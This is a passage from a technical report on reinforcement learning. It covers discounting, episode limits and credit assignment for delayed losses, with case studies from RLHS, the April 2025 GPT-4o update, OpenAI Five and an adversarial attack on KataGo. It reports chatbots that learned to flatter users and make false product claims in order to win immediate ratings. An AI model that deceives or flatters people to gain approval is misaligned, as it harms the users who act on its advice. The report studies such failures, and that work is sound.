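Discounting reduces the weight of later losses gradually, while a limit on episode length cuts it to zero. With γ = 1 and a limit of 60 turns, a loss at turn 59 counts in full and a loss at turn 61 doesn't count at all. Even a loss within the limit counts only if the final score measures it. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave their coding agent a reward of 1 if its change to a program passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. Code that passes the tests but will be awkward to extend therefore earns the same reward as clean code that passes.

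An episode can also end before it reaches its turn limit, and for slow-acting losses this may matter more than the limit itself. A coding agent usually ends its own episode by submitting its work. If it submits at turn 20, raising the limit from 60 turns to 600 doesn't change which consequences it learns from. The task ends at submission, so the effects on the next programmer still fall outside the episode. To include them, the designer would have to add the next programmer's work to the task.

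As with the effective horizon, the calendar time that a turn limit covers depends on the job. Sixty turns last two months for an agent that places one order a day, but perhaps an hour for one that edits files. Many slow losses therefore occur within the limit in the first job, and almost none do in the second.

### Training with shorter and longer limits

Two experiments varied how much of a task was used to train language-model agents. They show how a limit during training shapes behavior that persists after the limit is removed, although neither involved harm that occurs after the task ends.

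Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on the WebArena benchmark. Its tasks are set on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum, and most take around six steps. The model attempted the training tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps, and the researchers trained it to imitate its own successful runs. They then tested it with a limit of 30 steps.

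The agent trained with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly, but its results fell as training went on. In testing it often stopped too early, even though it was allowed 30 steps. The agent trained with a limit of 20 steps learned slowly. At first it associated going back or trying random links with success, because those actions appeared in runs that happened to succeed, and it needed several rounds of training to recover. The longer limit helped on a complicated content-management system but made little difference on the forum.

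The early stopping is only partly an effect of the horizon. Shen and colleagues point out that the agent also had less to learn from, because few runs succeed within five steps and those that do are short. Still, a model trained only on successes of five steps or fewer has no examples of a longer search that succeeds.

They then raised the limit during training from 10 to 30. In a larger experiment on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the untrained model succeeded 55.8% of the time. Training with a fixed limit of 10 raised this to 59.1%, a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%, and the rising limit raised it to 64.8%. The trained agents ranked in the same order on the full WebArena benchmark, where success was 23.8% with a fixed limit of 10, 19.0% with a fixed limit of 30 and 26.1% with the rising limit, against 18.3% without training. A long limit from the start evidently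 let the model wander before it could do the basic work.

In the second experiment, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) used no rewards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model working at a command line (*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*). They varied how much of each recording the model learned from, then gave it eight attempts at each task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench.

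| Tokens used from each recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| about 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| about 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| about 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

The total stayed flat at the end because, between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, the model gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others. The gains came mainly on tasks that require recovery from errors. In one task, the agent must modernise the build of an old Fortran program, and the build has to fail before the agent can repair it. Successes on this task rose from 2 of 8 with the shortest recordings to 7 of 8 with the longest. Models trained on short excerpts had seen few recoveries, because those happen late in a recording.

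The losses came partly from what Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. On a task to write a simple web scraper, the model trained on 8,000 tokens succeeded in all 8 attempts, while the one trained on 16,000 succeeded in 5. In its failed attempts, the 16,000-token model often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then either kept trying to fix it without success or broke the script. Its successful runs were also longer, averaging 12.7 steps compared with 10.8 for the model trained on 12,000 tokens. The 12,000-token model succeeded in only 3 of 8 attempts on the scraper, but with so few attempts per task, chance can affect the results considerably, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result on any single task.

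Starting short helped here too. A model trained first on 8,000 tokens and then on all the recordings long enough for 16,000 succeeded in 123 attempts, compared with 110 for a model trained on 16,000 throughout. The two-stage model also had extra rounds of training, which may explain part of the difference.

These results have mixed implications for slow-acting losses. Longer experience teaches agents to continue after a setback, which they can't learn from episodes that stop before it, but it doesn't automatically teach them when to leave something alone. Both experiments used success at the end as the only criterion, so neither can show whether longer training makes an agent more careful about what it leaves behind.

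### Ratings given before the outcome

A chat model's episode usually ends with its answer, and an evaluator's rating serves as the reward. If the evaluator rates advice before anyone has followed it, the consequences fall outside the episode, as they would if they came after a time limit. The evaluator can only predict them when rating the advice, and the model's answer can influence that prediction.

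Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what this does to a model that gives advice. In their main setting, a customer wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot sees a table of three products with their features and prices. The customer has to ask the chatbot about them, and then buys one or none. The two other settings involved restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and evaluators. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing.

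They measured the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale, rescaled to −1 to 1, and computed the customer's true utility. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it reaches 1 when the customer finds the best deal.

When the evaluator rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training and utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 and average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

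Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the rating. After the conversation, a language model simulated the customer's purchase and its outcome, and the evaluator saw that outcome before giving a rating. They call this hindsight simulation. The same chatbot now ended with a utility of +0.18 and an average rating of 0.41. In the television example, it said truthfully that none of the products had 8K resolution. Utility was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model produced the outcomes, so the simulation need not be very good. Crucially, the simulator can predict the outcome without relying on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing from raising false hopes.

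The researchers also ran a study in which 200 people shopped in ten of the test scenarios. Half dealt with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half with one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the regret rate measures how often they regretted the purchase.

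| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. A test that stopped there would have put the worse one very slightly ahead, so the study illustrates the problem with short tests as well as short episodes. It is good evidence that real people respond to these chatbots much as the simulated customers did. However, the training ratings came from a language model, so the study does not show what training on real people's ratings would produce.

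The harm in these experiments comes from a single purchase, and the customer discovers it at the next step, so it is late but not slow-acting in this report's sense. Part of the problem is also that the evaluator couldn't see the product table. Someone who checked the chatbot's claims against the table would have caught the false ones immediately. Hindsight helps most when the facts that would expose bad advice don't exist at the time it is given.

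Even with a simulation, an evaluator misses any harm that appears after the last simulated step. In the theoretical part of *RLHS*, the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, and ordinary ratings correspond to $N = 0$. As $N$ grows, the possible error shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $\gamma$ is the customer's discount factor. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture causes and effects that unfold over many stages.

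### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

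In training, the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users can press these buttons as soon as an answer appears, long before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-based reward.

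OpenAI ran its usual tests before the release, and the results generally looked good. The offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts. In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. Those comparisons relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the A/B tests shared a weakness with the training and would favor a model that had learned to win immediate approval.

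The company released the update based on these results. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that "we focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily.

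That explanation fits the training side fairly well. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the tests failed, because nobody needed a long test to notice the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who responded to the model's praise with "Oh God, please stop this". Before the release, some of OpenAI's own expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the numbers instead. OpenAI also admitted that none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Single prompts that invited flattery might well have caught the fault in an afternoon.

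So the tests failed at least as much because of what they measured as because of how long they ran. OpenAI's later commitments reflect this. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. The plan to measure satisfaction over a longer period addresses only the timing. Someone who enjoys being agreed with may be just as satisfied after six months, and a satisfaction score doesn't record the decisions that person made during those months, where the harm would show up.

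## Credit assignment: linking a late loss to the decision that caused it

If a designer sets γ to 1 and runs every episode until the last consequence has arrived, a late loss counts in full, but the agent may still fail to learn from it. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a task called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, then collects apples for a while, and finally reaches a door with a reward behind it. The door opens only if the agent took the key, and taking the key earns no reward at the time.

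An agent trained with γ = 1 learned to take the key when the apples brought almost the same reward in every episode. The same kind of agent did worse when the apple rewards varied more. The apples have nothing to do with the key, but the agent learns from the total reward, so variation in the apple rewards can hide the effect of the key.

Linking a late loss to the decision that caused it is a problem of credit assignment. The problem goes back to *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), where Minsky observed that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" and asked how to divide the credit among them. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues define the task as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit matters because the effects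 of luck would average out with unlimited experience.

### Two basic methods on a ten-step example

Suppose an agent runs a machine for ten steps, with no discounting (γ = 1). At step 1 it can oil the machine or not. If it doesn't, the machine breaks at step 10 and the agent loses 10. None of its other decisions matter.

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo, waits for the end of the episode and credits every decision with the return that followed it. After a breakdown, all ten decisions have a return of −10, so the nine harmless ones get as much blame as the skipped oiling. These errors average out over many episodes, because the harmless decisions are just as common in episodes without a breakdown. The method's estimates are therefore unbiased, meaning right on average.

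However, they are also noisy. Suppose each of the eight steps in between adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 5. The sum of these rewards has a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than the loss. For the effect of oiling to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 16 episodes with oiling and 16 without. With 800 steps in between, it would need about 1,600 of each.

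Hung and colleagues derive a similar relation for the updates to a policy:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx \frac{\text{squared length of the average update}}{C \times \text{variance of the rewards in between} + \text{other variance}}$$

Here $C$ does not depend on the rewards. Once the rewards between the decision and the loss account for most of the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, and the agent needs about twice as many episodes to compensate.

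The other basic method, temporal-difference learning, uses the bootstrapping described earlier. With γ = 1, the update after each step is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big),$$

where the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes and then notices that it is raining. The driver can revise the estimate immediately, without waiting to see how long the trip takes.

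In the machine example, let all estimates start at 0, leave out the chance rewards and set α = 1. The first episode with skipped oiling changes only the estimate for the unoiled machine at step 10, to −10. The second such episode changes the estimate for step 9, because the next state is now valued at −10. The loss moves back one step per episode, so it first counts against the decision at step 1 in the tenth episode. Designers usually choose a smaller α to limit the effect of chance. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the state just before the breakdown reaches half the loss after 7 such episodes, but the estimate for the state just after the skipped oiling needs about 87 episodes.

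Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) state in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates grows exponentially with the delay. In this example the number grows only in proportion to the delay, but correction is still slow when the delay is thousands of steps.

In return, the method is less noisy, because it judges the decision at step 1 by one reward and one estimate. Chance rewards at later steps affect that estimate only gradually. But the method is biased while its estimates are wrong, and sometimes they stay wrong. Suppose the agent can't tell an unoiled machine from an oiled one until it breaks, and it skips the oiling half the time. At every step after the first, a single estimate has to cover both machines, and it settles at −5. Skipping and oiling therefore look equally good however long training lasts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan,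 Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem. Monte Carlo avoids it because it does not use the states in between. A wholesaler whose customers are losing patience but still ordering as usual is like the unoiled machine, because its orders don't yet show the damage.

### Blending the two methods

Many algorithms combine the two methods through a parameter λ between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) defines the usual version. Let

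$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

be the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than the value function predicted. The credit for the action at step $t$ is then

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At λ = 0 only the first term remains, which gives temporal-difference learning. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, and the action gets credit for the whole observed return minus the value expected at the start. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes λ = 0.95 as a common choice.

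With λ = 0.95 and all estimates at 0, the skipped oiling receives $0.95^9$, or 63%, of the loss from the first breakdown, whereas with λ = 0 it would receive none. The blend therefore works well over ten steps, but if the breakdown came 100 steps after the decision, the share would be 0.6%.

OpenAI Five also used λ = 0.95. The weights $0.95^n$ add up to 20, so observed rewards count directly for about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play. As with the effective horizon, the weight declines gradually beyond that point, and after a minute it is about one ten-billionth. The training system also split games into pieces of 256 steps, about 34 seconds, and a reward in one piece could not count directly toward decisions in an earlier piece.

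Rewards from much later in the game could affect how OpenAI Five learned from a decision only through the value function, which estimates future reward. OpenAI Five won more games when its discount horizon was several minutes long, so the value function must have learned to recognise promising and dangerous positions well before their consequences occurred. Dota 2 makes this easier because gold, levels and destroyed buildings show who is ahead.

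Unlike lowering γ, lowering λ does not change the agent's goal. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, it introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

### Remedies from 2018 and 2019

RUDDER moves the reward back to the step that caused it. A recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, processes the episode and, after each step, predicts the total return for the whole episode. The change from one prediction to the next becomes the reward for that step. In the machine example, a well-trained network's prediction falls by 10 when the agent skips the oiling and then stays at that lower value, so the whole loss moves to step 1 and the breakdown adds no further loss. The total return stays the same, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies do too.

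In one test by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only its first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. Their method, RUDDER, learned the right pair much faster than temporal-difference learning and several forms of reward shaping, and its advantage grew with the delay. The improvement was smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER learned faster than PPO on 32 and ended with a higher score on 29. Its gains were clearest on games with long delays. The researchers acknowledge that RUDDER's recurrent network has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce false rewards.

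Hung and colleagues instead use the agent's memory to carry value back to earlier moments. Their agent stores a summary of each moment. To predict the reward at the door in Key-to-Door, it has to recall whether it took the key. When the recall is strong enough, the algorithm adds part of the predicted value to the reward at the remembered moment, so that taking the key is rewarded immediately and the apples in between are left out of the calculation. This agent learned to take the key under conditions where the others did not reliably learn to.

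The method also worked in a task about avoiding losses, where the agent lost 20 points at the end if it had taken no key, 10 if it had taken a blue key and 1 if it had taken a red one. The agent still had to take a key by accident in some early episodes, because otherwise it would have had nothing to recall. A misplaced recall can also reward an irrelevant moment, and the agent did slightly worse on one of the ordinary tasks that Hung and colleagues tried.

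Harutyunyan and colleagues look back from the outcome and ask how much more likely an action was, given what happened later. The weight of an outcome $y$ for an action $a$ in state $x$ is

$$\frac{h(a \mid x, y)}{\pi(a \mid x)},$$

where π is the policy's usual probability of the action and $h$ is its probability among episodes that reached $y$. If the agent skips the oiling half the time and every breakdown follows a skip, the weight for skipping is 1/0.5 = 2. A harmless decision is as common before breakdowns as elsewhere, so its weight is 1, which means no credit or blame. Oiling has a weight of 0, so a breakdown also improves the estimate for oiling, although the agent didn't oil the machine in that episode.

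This replaces a crude assumption in λ, which gives recent actions more credit just because they are recent. For a slow-acting loss, earlier actions often deserve more. But learning $h$ from limited data is difficult. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) called the method largely theoretical and noted that researchers had demonstrated it only on very simple problems.

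*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several successors to RUDDER that also redistribute the return. One divides it equally among all steps, and another fits it to random selections of steps. Equal shares are easy to compute, but they don't show which step mattered in a single episode.

### Remembering is not enough

Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, are good at using information from far back in a sequence, but that doesn't necessarily mean they help with credit assignment. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately, using a long corridor that ends in a junction.

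In one version, the agent sees a sign at the start showing which way to turn at the end, and must remember it. Credit assignment is easy because every wrong step along the corridor brings an immediate penalty. Transformers solved this version even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, while the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, began to fail at 250.

In the other version, the sign is one step to the left of the starting point, so the agent must first step away from the junction to read it. That step doesn't affect the rewards until the end. With a delay of 250 steps, both kinds of network failed, although the transformer could retain information for far longer. Transformers did help with delays of about 100 steps. Adding layers improved results at these medium delays but not at long ones.

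The networks were small and learned from scratch, so the experiment does not show what a large pretrained model could do. A language model can also read its own log and reason that an empty shelf on Monday explains a lost customer on Friday. This reasoning may improve the agent's choices for the rest of the run, but it changes the policy only if training then rewards the better choices.

### One score for a whole run

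For language-model agents, the standard method is close to pure Monte Carlo. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) explains GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model attempts the same task several times, and every token in an attempt gets credit equal to that attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each token gets +0.75 in the successful attempts and −0.25 in the others. In a failed attempt, a wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty per token as the dozens of sensible actions after it.

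This works well enough for short answers, but coding agents often take 20 to 100 turns or more. Zhang cites a research team that found agents trained this way fell into an "echo trap", in which they repeated the same safe actions.

Researchers have adapted all the older remedies to language models. Some methods score each turn. AgentPRM uses bootstrapping to train a value function for turns, and its developers reported that it needed about an eighth as much data as a version that labelled turns by playing them out. TARL has a language model judge each turn, which raised the pass rate by more than 6% on τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools in conversation. GiGPO compares different actions taken from the same state in different runs, and it beat GRPO on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

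Other methods branch from an intermediate point. VinePPO, developed for mathematics, has the model finish a partial solution several times and uses the average score as the value of that point. In the machine example, this would mean copying the unoiled machine at step 2 and running the copies to the end, by which time they would all have broken. A complete copy includes the wear that the agent cannot see, so branching accounts for wear that an ordinary value function misses. But every copy has to run until the loss arrives, and the method cannot be applied to real customers because they cannot be copied.

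Hindsight methods replace the copies with a language model's judgment. HCAPO has a model read the finished run and write alternative continuations for each turn. Like the overseer in MONA, that model can identify short deliveries as the cause of a loss only if it has information that they drive customers away. Zhang also proves that if a hidden condition determines both what the agent does and how the outcome depends on it, the same text record can fit an action that helps and one that harms. In that case, no method can tell which from the record alone.

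There is fairly good evidence that assigning credit more finely helps in runs of moderate length. Zhang reports that existing tests covered runs of 5 to 30 turns, and warns that at 50 to 100 turns even scoring each turn may be too expensive and unreliable. The improvements also come from separate studies with different models and budgets. Of 27 agent papers that Zhang checked closely, only 9 repeated their training runs, so chance may explain some of the smaller gains.

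### Many small causes, one late effect

The loss is easier to trace when a single skipped oiling causes all of it. Suppose instead that the agent can skip the oiling at each of the ten steps, and each skip adds 1 to a repair bill at the end. With the same chance rewards as before, measuring the effect of one particular skip takes about 1,600 episodes with it and 1,600 without. That is a hundred times as many as for the single cause, because the effect is a tenth as large and the number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size.

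A neural network can treat all ten decisions as instances of one habit and pool the evidence, instead of learning about each step separately. It then needs about 320 episodes in total. If the agent either skips the oiling throughout an episode or never skips it, 32 are enough, the same as for the single large cause. So a slow-acting failure that always takes the same form may be learnable. Evidence about shortcuts in a growing program is harder to pool, because each shortcut looks different. If the agent skips the oiling in every episode, it has no episodes with oiling for comparison.

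Credit assignment is harder when a loss occurs only after the number of bad decisions reaches a threshold. Suppose the machine breaks if the agent skips at least six of the ten oilings. If the agent skips nine, undoing any one skip still leaves eight, and the machine still breaks. A method that removes one decision at a time and checks whether the outcome changes would therefore assign no blame to any of the nine. Hindsight weights do better. If the agent skips each oiling half the time, each skip occurs in 66% of the episodes that end in a breakdown, so every skip gets some blame.

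Shapley values, a method from game theory that Zhang describes, also handle this case. They average a decision's effect over every order in which the decisions could be added. Here they would assign each of the nine skips a ninth of the loss. The exact calculation needs an outcome for every combination of decisions. Nine decisions have 512 combinations and a hundred have about $10^{30}$, so in practice researchers estimate the values from samples.

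The problem is much easier if the damage is visible as it builds up. If the value function receives a reading of the machine's wear, each skip lowers its estimate immediately, and the chance rewards hardly matter.

Designers can sometimes give the value function information that the policy lacks, during training only. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the StarCraft agent AlphaStar had a value function that received parts of the game hidden from the policy, and this improved its training. SWEET-RL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does something similar for language models. In a simulated business, the value function could receive each customer's remaining goodwill, so that a short delivery would count against the agent on the day it happened. This works only if the designer already knows that goodwill matters and has built it into the simulation.

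## Slow strategies absent from training: defeats in Dota 2 and Go

Better credit assignment helps an agent learn only from the kinds of losses that occur in its training. Self-play can leave some kinds out, because the agent faces only itself and its past versions, and a human opponent may use a slow plan that none of them ever tried.

Such a defeat can look just like the result of a short horizon, since in both cases the agent does well for a long time and then loses. The agent's forecasts can tell the two apart. If discounting is the cause, the agent may forecast its defeat correctly and still take a small gain now, because the defeat carries so little weight. If the agent has never met the strategy, it will forecast a win until the trap closes. A longer horizon would change the first agent's choices, but giving more weight to the final result doesn't help an agent that predicts the wrong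 result. (The comparison needs an undiscounted forecast of who will win, because a discounted one could look healthy in both cases.)

### Two defeats at The International

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Both bases keep sending out creeps, weak computer-controlled troops that march along the lanes and attack whatever they meet. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

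In August 2018 OpenAI Five played two games at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, and lost both. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, after about 51 minutes, and to a team of Chinese star players after 45. In both games it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. Against paiN it recovered from a poor start and then lost to a series of strategic pushes.

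*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that early versions of the agent preferred large group fights to gathering resources. They often won in under 20 minutes, but if the enemy avoided early fights, they fell far behind and lost games that often lasted more than 45 minutes. A short horizon would explain this pattern fairly well. OpenAI was still lengthening the horizon at the time, and even with a seven-minute horizon, a defeat half an hour away keeps only about 1% of its weight.

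However, a heavy focus on the early game doesn't necessarily mean that the horizon is too short. The commentator gwern remarked on this focus in a Reddit discussion of the Benchmark, three public games that OpenAI Five had played against strong players on August 5. When another user asked whether the focus might simply be optimal play, gwern conceded that it could be. OpenAI Five had won the first two games in under 25 minutes each.

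Two unusual conditions at The International could also explain the defeats. A third party chose the heroes, whereas OpenAI Five normally picked its own. Also, until six days before the tournament, the agent had trained with an invulnerable courier for each hero. These couriers kept delivering healing items, so the heroes could attack without going home to recover. At The International, each team had a single courier that the enemy could kill. OpenAI blamed the defeats on too little training, bugs and the parts of the agent that still followed hand-written scripts, and did not think the courier change caused them.

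Earlier games make both peculiarities less convincing as the main cause. Two weeks before the event, OpenAI Five played three private games against the professional team Team Secret, with heroes it picked itself and the extra couriers. It won one in 17 minutes and lost the others after 49 and 39 minutes. The following October it beat another team, Team Lithium, twice with the line-ups from The International, and both games lasted more than 48 minutes. Those wins show that the later agent could win long games with these line-ups, but the line-ups may still have done harm in August, when the agent had trained for less time and faced different opponents.

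### The Arena and split-pushing

OpenAI (2019) announced in April that its agent, OpenAI Five, had beaten the world champions, OG, in two straight games. It then let the public play against the agent for four days, in an event called the Arena. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, to 29 teams. OpenAI's reported win rate of 99.4% counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

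In a blog post written before the Arena, Irpan (2019) guessed that somebody would find a strategy unusual enough to work. Visitors to an earlier event had found tricks that beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot, and many more people would now be trying. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games. One team eventually won ten in a row, nearly a quarter of all the agent's losses. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a team that found a good plan could repeat it against an unchanged opponent.

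The esports site ONE Esports describes how the team won. The players relied on split-pushing, attacking along separate lanes and avoiding full-team fights. They also killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 have "backdoor protection", which makes them much harder to damage when the attacking heroes arrive without creeps, so OpenAI Five's heroes could reach the base but not break through. The human players used invisibility to slip in, damage a building and escape. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, and once the Ancient was exposed, the players destroyed it quickly with items they had bought for attacking buildings.

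Split-pushing is a slow-acting strategy in most respects. Losing a single tower rarely decides a game, but towers are never rebuilt, and a team that has lost enough of them can no longer protect its Ancient. But a short horizon explains these defeats poorly. OpenAI's reward function gave 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a tower and 6 for a barracks, compared with 5 for winning the game, and it subtracted the enemy's rewards from the agent's own. Two-thirds of the reward for a building accrued as it lost health. If a training opponent had worn down OpenAI Five's buildings by split-pushing, the agent would have received the penalty within seconds. The agent's horizon had also reached 14 minutes by then, so a defeat half an hour away kept about 12% of its weight.

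It seems more likely that the agent had too little practice against split-pushing. At one stage, OpenAI's agents tended to gather all five heroes in one lane and fight whoever came. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this a local minimum, a habit that is hard to leave because small changes to it do worse. Grouping together brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the heroes gave up the resources in the other two lanes. When both teams play like this, neither practises split-pushing or learns to defend against it. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random lanes and penalising them for leaving, although a later experiment found that this made little difference. The final agent spread its heroes more but still relied heavily on group battles. OpenAI did not report how often its agents split-pushed in training, so this explanation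 is an inference.

The two causes may have worked together. A short horizon favours quick fights, and an agent that always plays against copies with the same preference gets no practice against patient opponents. Lengthening the horizon later doesn't supply that practice by itself, and neither do games against older versions. OpenAI gave every past version a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and chose high-scoring versions as opponents more often. This system can bring back old strategies that still work, but not strategies that no version has used.

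During the Arena, nadipity and other OpenAI developers answered questions on Reddit. One player suggested that the agent was bad at long-term planning and would never, for instance, set a trap for a hero who habitually split-pushed. A developer writing as suchenzang replied that it was hard to compare the agent's play with human reasoning, but that the agent had learned to counter the strategies it had developed in its own training. The reply defended the agent but also described its limitation, since the agent had not learned to counter strategies that were absent from its training.

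Hand-written scripts probably explain part of the trouble with invisibility. A script bought all the agent's items, and after a certain point it stopped buying consumables, items that a hero uses up. Most items that reveal invisible heroes are consumables, so late in a game the agent may have had no way to see its attackers, whatever it had learned. ONE Esports reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripts "a clear weakness that won't change with training" but thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility. The scripts don't explain why the agent was slow to defend the Ancient, since the learned policy controlled the heroes' movements.

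These tactics did not work for everyone. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose heroes to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses, including Riki, who can turn invisible. OG lost two games, in 38 and 21 minutes. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody in the Arena had found an easy exploit like those that beat hand-written bots, although the players had pooled what they learned about OpenAI Five's weaknesses. Beating it by split-pushing evidently took a lot of skill.

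An experiment could separate the causes by training two copies of the agent, one against split-pushers while keeping the original horizon, and the other against its usual opponents with a longer horizon. OpenAI ended its competitive work on Dota 2 after the Arena. Researchers have come closer to such an experiment in Go.

### The ring that KataGo could not judge

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it learns that estimate from complete games by predicting which side won. The training data therefore includes the delay between a mistake and its consequences. No discount factor or time limit hides the result, so a loss counts in full even when it comes 150 moves after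 the mistake.

When choosing a move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker won all 1,000 test games when KataGo played without search, 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well, and it lost to a Go novice on the research team.

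One published game shows the method. KataGo plays Black at 1,600 visits. White, the attacker, plays poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. A strong human player would also prefer Black. At move 20 White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, meaning White can't save it if Black chooses to capture it. White otherwise stays close to the edges and lets Black dominate the centre.

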